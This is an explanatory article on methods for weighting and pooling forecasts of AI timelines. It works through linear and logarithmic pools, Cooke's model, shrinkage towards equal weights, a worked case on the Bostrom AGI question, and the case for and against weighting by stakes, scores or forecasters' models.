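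A logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds instead of probabilities, can also give a more extreme result than a linear pool. For forecasts of 40%, 10% and 4% with equal weights, it gives 12.7% instead of 18%. It reacts strongly to probabilities near zero, and a single forecast of 0% can force the pool to 0%. The choice made almost no difference on the project's questions, where the superforecasters' formula scored 0.156 with averaged probabilities and 0.157 with averaged log-odds.

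### Cooke's model and contribution weights

Roger Cooke's classical model combines the judgments of small panels of experts, using ranges instead of single probabilities. An organiser would apply it to forecasts of dates or benchmark scores as follows.

1. Ask each expert for a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile on a set of test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn.
2. Count how many answers fall below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and the 50th, between the 50th and the 95th, and above the 95th. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
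3. Calculate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much. This is the calibration score.
4. Measure how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad reference distribution. This is the information score.
5. Multiply the two scores to get the weight, and give zero to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

The calibration score changes very quickly. Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions, and their misses are split equally between too high and too low.

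| Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

Two more misses cut the calibration score by a factor of eight, and another two cut it by a factor of more than fifty. Information scores rarely differ by nearly this much between experts on the same panel, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. This prevents experts from gaining influence by giving narrow ranges that are usually wrong. But a couple of unlucky questions can also remove an expert from the panel, and one surprising year in AI could push several answers out of range at once.

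David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting people by their contribution to the crowd instead of their individual accuracy. For each resolved question, the organiser calculates the Brier score of the crowd's average, removes one person, and calculates it again. If the crowd does worse without that person, their contribution is positive. The organiser averages each person's differences over all questions, drops everybody whose average isn't positive, and weights the rest in proportion to their averages.

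Atanasov and colleagues cite Budescu and Chen's finding that top performers also tend to make positive contributions. Performance and contribution can still differ, for example when three people who rely on the same model all say 60% on two questions, a fourth says 10% on both, and one of the two events happens.

| | Own Brier score | Contribution to the crowd | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
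| Each of the three who said 60% | 0.26 | 0.004 | 18% |
| The one who said 10% | 0.41 | 0.009 | 45% |

The fourth forecaster has by far the worst score but earns the largest weight, because he pulled the average from 60% to a more accurate 47.5%. Rewarding this effect is attractive for AI timelines, where several forecasters may rely on one model and a dissenter could supply something the crowd lacks. However, the new weights overshoot, producing a forecast of 37.5% and a Brier score of 0.266 on these same two questions, worse than the 0.251 from equal weights. A forecaster's contribution measures the effect of removing her altogether, not the best weight to give her.

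### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A simple average of forecasts often beats an average with carefully estimated weights, a finding economists call the "forecast combination puzzle". The best weights can never do worse than equal weights, but they are unknown, and estimating them from a short record adds errors that can easily outweigh the benefit.

Take two people who forecast a series of numbers, such as next year's benchmark scores. Neither is biased, their errors are independent, and the second person's errors are typically 10% larger. The best weight for each is in proportion to the inverse of the squared error:

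best weight on the better forecaster = 1.1² / (1² + 1.1²) = 54.75%

| | Average squared error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5525 |
| Best weights | 0.5475 |

Even the best weights would reduce the average squared error by less than 1% compared with equal weights. A reader has to estimate the weights from past errors, though, and after *n* questions the estimate is typically off by about 0.5/√n. With 20 questions that is 11 percentage points, more than twice the distance between the best weight and an equal one. The estimated weights then produce an average squared error of about 0.575, 4% higher than equal weights do. They don't match equal weights until the two people have answered about 109 independent questions.

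The result is very different when forecasters differ widely in skill. If the second person's errors are twice as large, the best weight on the first is 80%, equal weights raise the squared error by more than half, and estimated weights beat equal ones after only a few questions. This probably explains much of the Good Judgment Project's success. It had hundreds of volunteers, ranging from excellent to careless, and well over a hundred questions a season. The formula also helped less among superforecasters, who were similar in skill. A panel of prominent AI forecasters is probably closer to the superforecasters in its range of skill, and has a much shorter record.

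Shared errors make the problem worse. If the errors of the two people in the first example had a correlation of 0.95, the best weights would be 137.5% on the better forecaster and minus 37.5% on the other, and the combined forecast could fall outside the range between their two forecasts. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights would be 96% and 4%. There are too few independent AI questions for a reader to tell which correlation is right.

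### Shrinking weights towards equality

The usual remedy is to move only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones:

weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) × equal weight

With λ at 0 every forecaster counts the same, and with λ at 1 the reader fully trusts the estimates. The best λ depends on how far the true best weight is from equality, relative to the estimate's likely error. The best λ for the two forecasters whose errors differ by 10% is given below.

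| Past questions | Best λ | Final weight if the estimate is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 52% |
| 109 | 0.50 | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 64% |

After 20 questions, most of an apparent lead is probably luck, so a forecaster who seems to deserve 65% should get 52%. A reader won't know the true difference in skill, but can test several values of λ by computing weights from the first half of a record and scoring the combined forecast on the second half. If no value above zero helps, equal weights are the safest choice. The Good Judgment Project added some similar protection by fitting its formula's settings with elastic net regularization, which penalises extreme values.

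Weights based on logarithmic scores need a different adjustment, because they multiply with each event. A reader can reduce every forecaster's total score by the same factor before converting it into a weight:

weight ∝ starting weight × e^(η × S)

where η is the number of independent questions that the record is really worth, divided by the number of questions in it. Suppose one surprise, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, decided all three events that Nora, Omar and Lena bet on. The record is then worth one question, and η is a third. If they start with equal weights, Omar's weight is 44% instead of 66%, Lena's is 29% and Nora's is 27%.

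## Weighting real AI timeline forecasts: a worked case

A simple question from 2022 can illustrate the whole weighting procedure. In its tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert gave it 9%. Both groups answered the same question over the same few months, so a reader can combine their forecasts without converting them first.

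With equal weights, a linear pool gives 5%. In a logarithmic pool, the log-odds of −4.60 and −2.31 average −3.45, which is a probability of 3.1%. The choice of pool changes the answer by about two percentage points, before the reader considers anyone's record.

### Adding the track record

On the four AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the experts had assigned the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did.

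If the four outcomes were independent, the factors would multiply to 65, and the experts should get 98.5% of the weight. If all four came from one surprise about the speed of AI progress, the record counts as a single question, so the odds are the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1, and the experts get 74%. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups did equally well, which brings the weights back to 50% each.

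| How the record counts | Odds in favour of the experts | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 to 1 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Four independent AI questions | 65 to 1 | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Four AI questions worth 1.4 independent ones | 4.3 to 1 | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Four AI questions worth one | 2.8 to 1 | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| All 38 questions | 1 to 1 | 5.0% | 3.1% |

The four AI results weren't independent, and the tie on all 38 questions includes subjects such as the price of hydrogen. The rows in between are more reasonable, but they still range from 5.2% to 7.5%.

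The same weights change the pooled forecast by more percentage points when the deadline is later. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of an affirmation by 2050, and AI experts gave 46%. The linear pool is 33% with equal weights, 39% if the AI record is worth one question and 46% if it is worth four.

### The people behind the medians

All of these figures treat each group as if it were one person. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters gave forecasts on the Bostrom question, but only five AI experts did (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

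The median of five answers is the third highest, so the experts' 9% is one person's forecast. If that person had said 5% and this had still been the median, the equally weighted linear pool would have been 3%. Adding the tournament's other experts, who specialised in subjects such as nuclear weapons and biological risks, raises the number of experts to between 12 and 15 and lowers their median to 3%. The linear pool is then 2% with equal weights and 3% with odds of 65 to 1, both lower than every linear pool in the table. The choice of whom to count as an expert therefore mattered more than the weights did.

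If each person gets one vote, and we use the group medians of 1% for every superforecaster and 9% for each of the five AI experts, the average is about 2%. This still isn't a true average of individual forecasts, because a group's median can differ from its mean. For example, five experts who said 1%, 3%, 9%, 15% and 40% would have a median of 9% and a mean of 13.6%.

Such disagreement is common. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts on the institute's later panel to each person's own uncertainty, and the other half to differences between people. Weighting whole groups hides whether the experts who did well on the mathematics benchmarks also gave AGI a high chance. The tournament's raw data are public, so somebody could score each participant and repeat the calculation person by person.

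Superforecasters also disagree with each other about AI. In January 2023, according to Hadshar, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes them as especially successful superforecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI. Their figure was thirty times that of the tournament's superforecasters, although they were forecasting a different milestone, a demanding version of the Turing test, and ChatGPT had come out since the tournament closed.

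Wording the AGI question differently would also have changed the inputs. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour, or transform the economy just as profoundly. Superforecasters said 13%, although they had given Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 a 20.5% chance. The median AI expert said 20%, compared with 46% for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050, though many more experts answered the later survey. Any weighting of 13% and 20% gives at most 20%, while the lowest pool for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 is 33%.

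The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the calculation is very weak evidence about the probability today. It does show how sensitive a combined forecast is to a reader's choices.

### Current forecasts

The table compares the main recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures account for the 20% chance its panel gives to AGI not arriving before 2100.

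| Source | When made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, on the same condition | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus crowd | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | 25% by September 2026, 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 |
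| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 40% by 2047 |
| Kalshi traders | April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 26 cents before 2028, 44 cents before 2030 |

Only two comparisons in the table concern the same event. One is between the AI Futures Project's and Zvi's forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher. If "likely" means 60% and "somewhat under 50%" means 45%, any weighting gives a result between those two figures. The other is between the institute's experts and superforecasters, whose median dates are three years apart. Weights make little difference in either case. The forecasts that are decades apart, such as the AI Futures Project's and the expert panel's, describe different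 milestones, so weighting can't reconcile them.

The panel's superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than its experts do. They give an earlier date for AGI, and their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. In 2022, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they earned their 65-to-1 advantage by expecting AI to advance quickly. Applying that advantage to the current forecasts would push the combined date for AGI later.

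In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each of several scenarios of AI progress as the closest to reality. A hurried reader may mistake these percentages for probabilities. If everyone is certain that 30% of panelists will choose the fastest scenario, the chance that most of them choose it is zero, not 30%. The discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error of this kind.

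Nobody in the table forecasts what Bostrom will say, but a reader can estimate it from forecasts of when the AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's lowest figure for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is 35% before 2028, provided that nobody slows development down. If Bostrom had an 80% chance of affirming such an AI's arrival before the deadline, the probability that he does so would be at least 28%. No weighted average of 1% and 9% can exceed 9%. A reader who finds the AI Futures figure plausible should therefore discard the 2022 forecasts instead of reweighting them.

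### What stake weights would require

Of the forecasters in the table, only the traders have published prices backed by money. Weighting by money at risk would therefore give the traders all the weight, and the result would be a forecast of OpenAI's announcements.

Weighting the traders individually would take information that exchanges don't publish. On its page about Anthropic's first sale of shares, Polymarket shows prices, current offers and $319,365 of trading. That total isn't the amount at stake, since a trader who buys a contract and then sells it has added to the total twice and has nothing left to lose. To turn bets into weights, a reader would also need to know

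- what probability each trader believes;
- how large the bet is compared with the trader's wealth;
- what else the trader owns or earns that depends on AI;
- how much the trader would value money after the milestone.

The last two matter here as they did for the 2026 growth bet. A programmer who expects AGI to halve her income, and so to double the value of a dollar to her, might buy "yes" at 44 cents as insurance. She breaks even at a probability of 0.44 / (0.44 + 2 × 0.56), or 28%, so she might buy even if she believes the probability is only 30%.

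### The case for and against weighting by stakes

Money at risk gives people a reason to be careful and sincere, but on AI timelines it can also lead them to bet against their own forecasts. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance, but expects a dollar to be worth a fifth as much to her once AGI arrives, should buy "no" at 70 cents. Anyone weighting forecasts by stake would then count her as a sceptic.

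Supporters of stakes can answer that people should bet on nearer events that don't change the value of money, such as next year's benchmark scores. This works, but the resulting weights would reflect people's starting wealth as well as their accuracy. A reader could exclude wealth by scoring the same forecasts instead.

Company leaders are a harder case, because they have more at stake in AI than anyone else. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that their incentives make their forecasts a weak data point, and compares them to the heads of cryptocurrency and tobacco companies talking about their own products. But Todd found that someone who had taken "in six months" from a company leader to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well over the period he examined. If that pattern is stable, it makes more sense to correct the leaders' dates than to give their forecasts a low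 weight, which would discard useful information.

### The case for and against weighting by scores

Researchers proposed scoring AI experts long before most of today's forecasts existed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of researchers, noted that many of its milestones were expected within a decade and would give evidence about how reliable individual experts are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Scores have the advantage that anyone can check them and they don't depend on wealth.

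The choice of questions and grading method can determine which forecasters look good. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had been settled, and only one of those had come true. The four misses included predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Todd judged company leaders only slightly too optimistic over much the same period. Both judgments can be fair, because a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss on the website but as a small error in Todd's comparison. The website also selects for bold predictions and grades them as hits or misses, whereas a proper scoring rule requires probabilities.

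Forecasters who grade themselves face the same choices. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first estimated, by averaging over categories of predictions, that AI was advancing at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. Averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained why they preferred the lower figure. Still, a milestone two years into the scenario would arrive after 37 months at 65% and after 29 months at 84%. The AI Futures Project had dropped some older predictions by the August regrading, so the August grade and the first one don't measure quite the same thing.

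An organiser can fix much of this by choosing the questions and the scoring rule before anyone answers, and a reader can help by keeping weights close to equal until the record is long. Some questions will still be uninformative. When the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Whatever the outcome, those two medians will score almost the same.

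A longer record wouldn't show whether skill on short questions carries over to AGI, and AI forecasters are a clear example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Because they can answer thousands of questions, luck soon has little effect on their scores, and weighting strictly by score would give them most of the influence. But nobody yet knows how quickly their advantage fades on other kinds of question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, they did significantly worse. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional too, since they assume that nobody slows AI down.

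Weighting forecasters by score also can't correct an error they all share. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and the later panel's forecasts of programming benchmarks were also too low. If the whole group keeps missing in the same direction, a reader should shift the combined forecast to compensate, which matters more than fine-tuning the weights.

### The case for and against judging the models directly

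A reader can also examine the forecasters' reasons. Zvi writes that what matters is what happens next, not past predictive failures. A reader can revise an argument within a day of learning a new fact, but that fact takes years to affect a track record.

The AI Futures Project published a model in August 2026 that is simple enough to check by hand. It starts from the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until the uplift reaches 20, when the model predicts an Automated Coder. With an uplift of *u* today and a doubling time of *d* months, the wait is

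months = d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

| Uplift today | Where the uplift comes from | Doubling time | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's employees | 3.5 months | 9 months | spring 2027 |
| 2 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | High end of a study by METR | 5 months | 33 months | spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | Low end of the same study | 5 months | 44 months | spring 2030 |

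(METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, after an adjustment by the AI Futures Project, and the last two rows borrow Kokotajlo's doubling time.)

The calculation turns a general dispute about timelines into a narrower one about how much AI helps programmers today. Employees probably overestimate the help they get. METR thought its study underestimated that help, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A reader can weigh those two biases without knowing anyone's forecasting record.

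Models can be wrong soon after publication. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their full model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They examined several explanations for the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

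In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November he thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence justified earlier dates, but a forecast that shifts by several years within months should have a wider distribution than its model produces.

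Agreement between models can be misleading when one person chose all their inputs. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from coding uplift, company revenue and task length all gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The group admitted that confirmation bias might have influenced its choices, and Lifland had seen some results from the simple uplift model before setting his inputs. Three calculations by one person deserve more weight than one calculation, but far less than three independent forecasts.

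Outsiders can't check some of the most important evidence. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) On the redacted points, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, so they still need to decide how much weight to give each forecaster.

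Other data suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared popular forecasts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's benchmark trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, so his findings and METR's could both be right, but about different companies. They could also both be right about the same company if AI speeds up research as a whole but still fails at long tasks on its own.

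Argument alone may not bring forecasters closer to agreement. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of the AI experts' forecasts on the Bostrom question tripled, while the superforecasters' shrank by 42%. There were only five experts, so one person's change of mind could explain much of the increase.

A defender of models can fairly reply that a visible mistake is useful. The AI Futures model gave a probability to something that METR then measured, so readers can score it. If a rival model had given the observed speed-up a 12% chance, its weight relative to the AI Futures model should at least triple. The uplift formula also shows which measurement would change the date most. A survey median of 2050 doesn't show this, though it may reflect doubts that no model includes. Brendan Halstead allowed for such doubts when he lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from his model's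 70% to 60%.

### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Averaging different milestones | Nobody can say which test, vote or announcement would settle the combined forecast. |
| Dropping a condition | A forecast "if nobody slows AI down" or "if AGI arrives before 2100" appears without the "if". |
| Using a stale forecast | It predates a major release or report, or its author has since published another. |
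| Treating a group's median as one careful forecaster | The number of people is missing, or one changed answer would move the result. |
| Carrying a group's weight over to a new panel | The group's members or views have changed since it earned the weight. |
| Counting one surprise several times | A handful of questions gives one side more than 95% of the weight. |
| Choosing the questions after the outcomes | Another reasonable list reverses the ranking. |
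| Counting one model several times | Several forecasts move on the same day for the same reason. |
| Reading a predicted share as a probability | The question asks what percentage of people will agree, choose or vote. |
| Reading trading volume as money at risk | The figure keeps growing while open positions stay the same. |
| Reading a bet as a belief | The bettor's income, wealth or survival depends on the same event. |
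| Adjusting weights when everyone is biased | All the forecasters missed in the same direction, so the outcome fell outside their range. |
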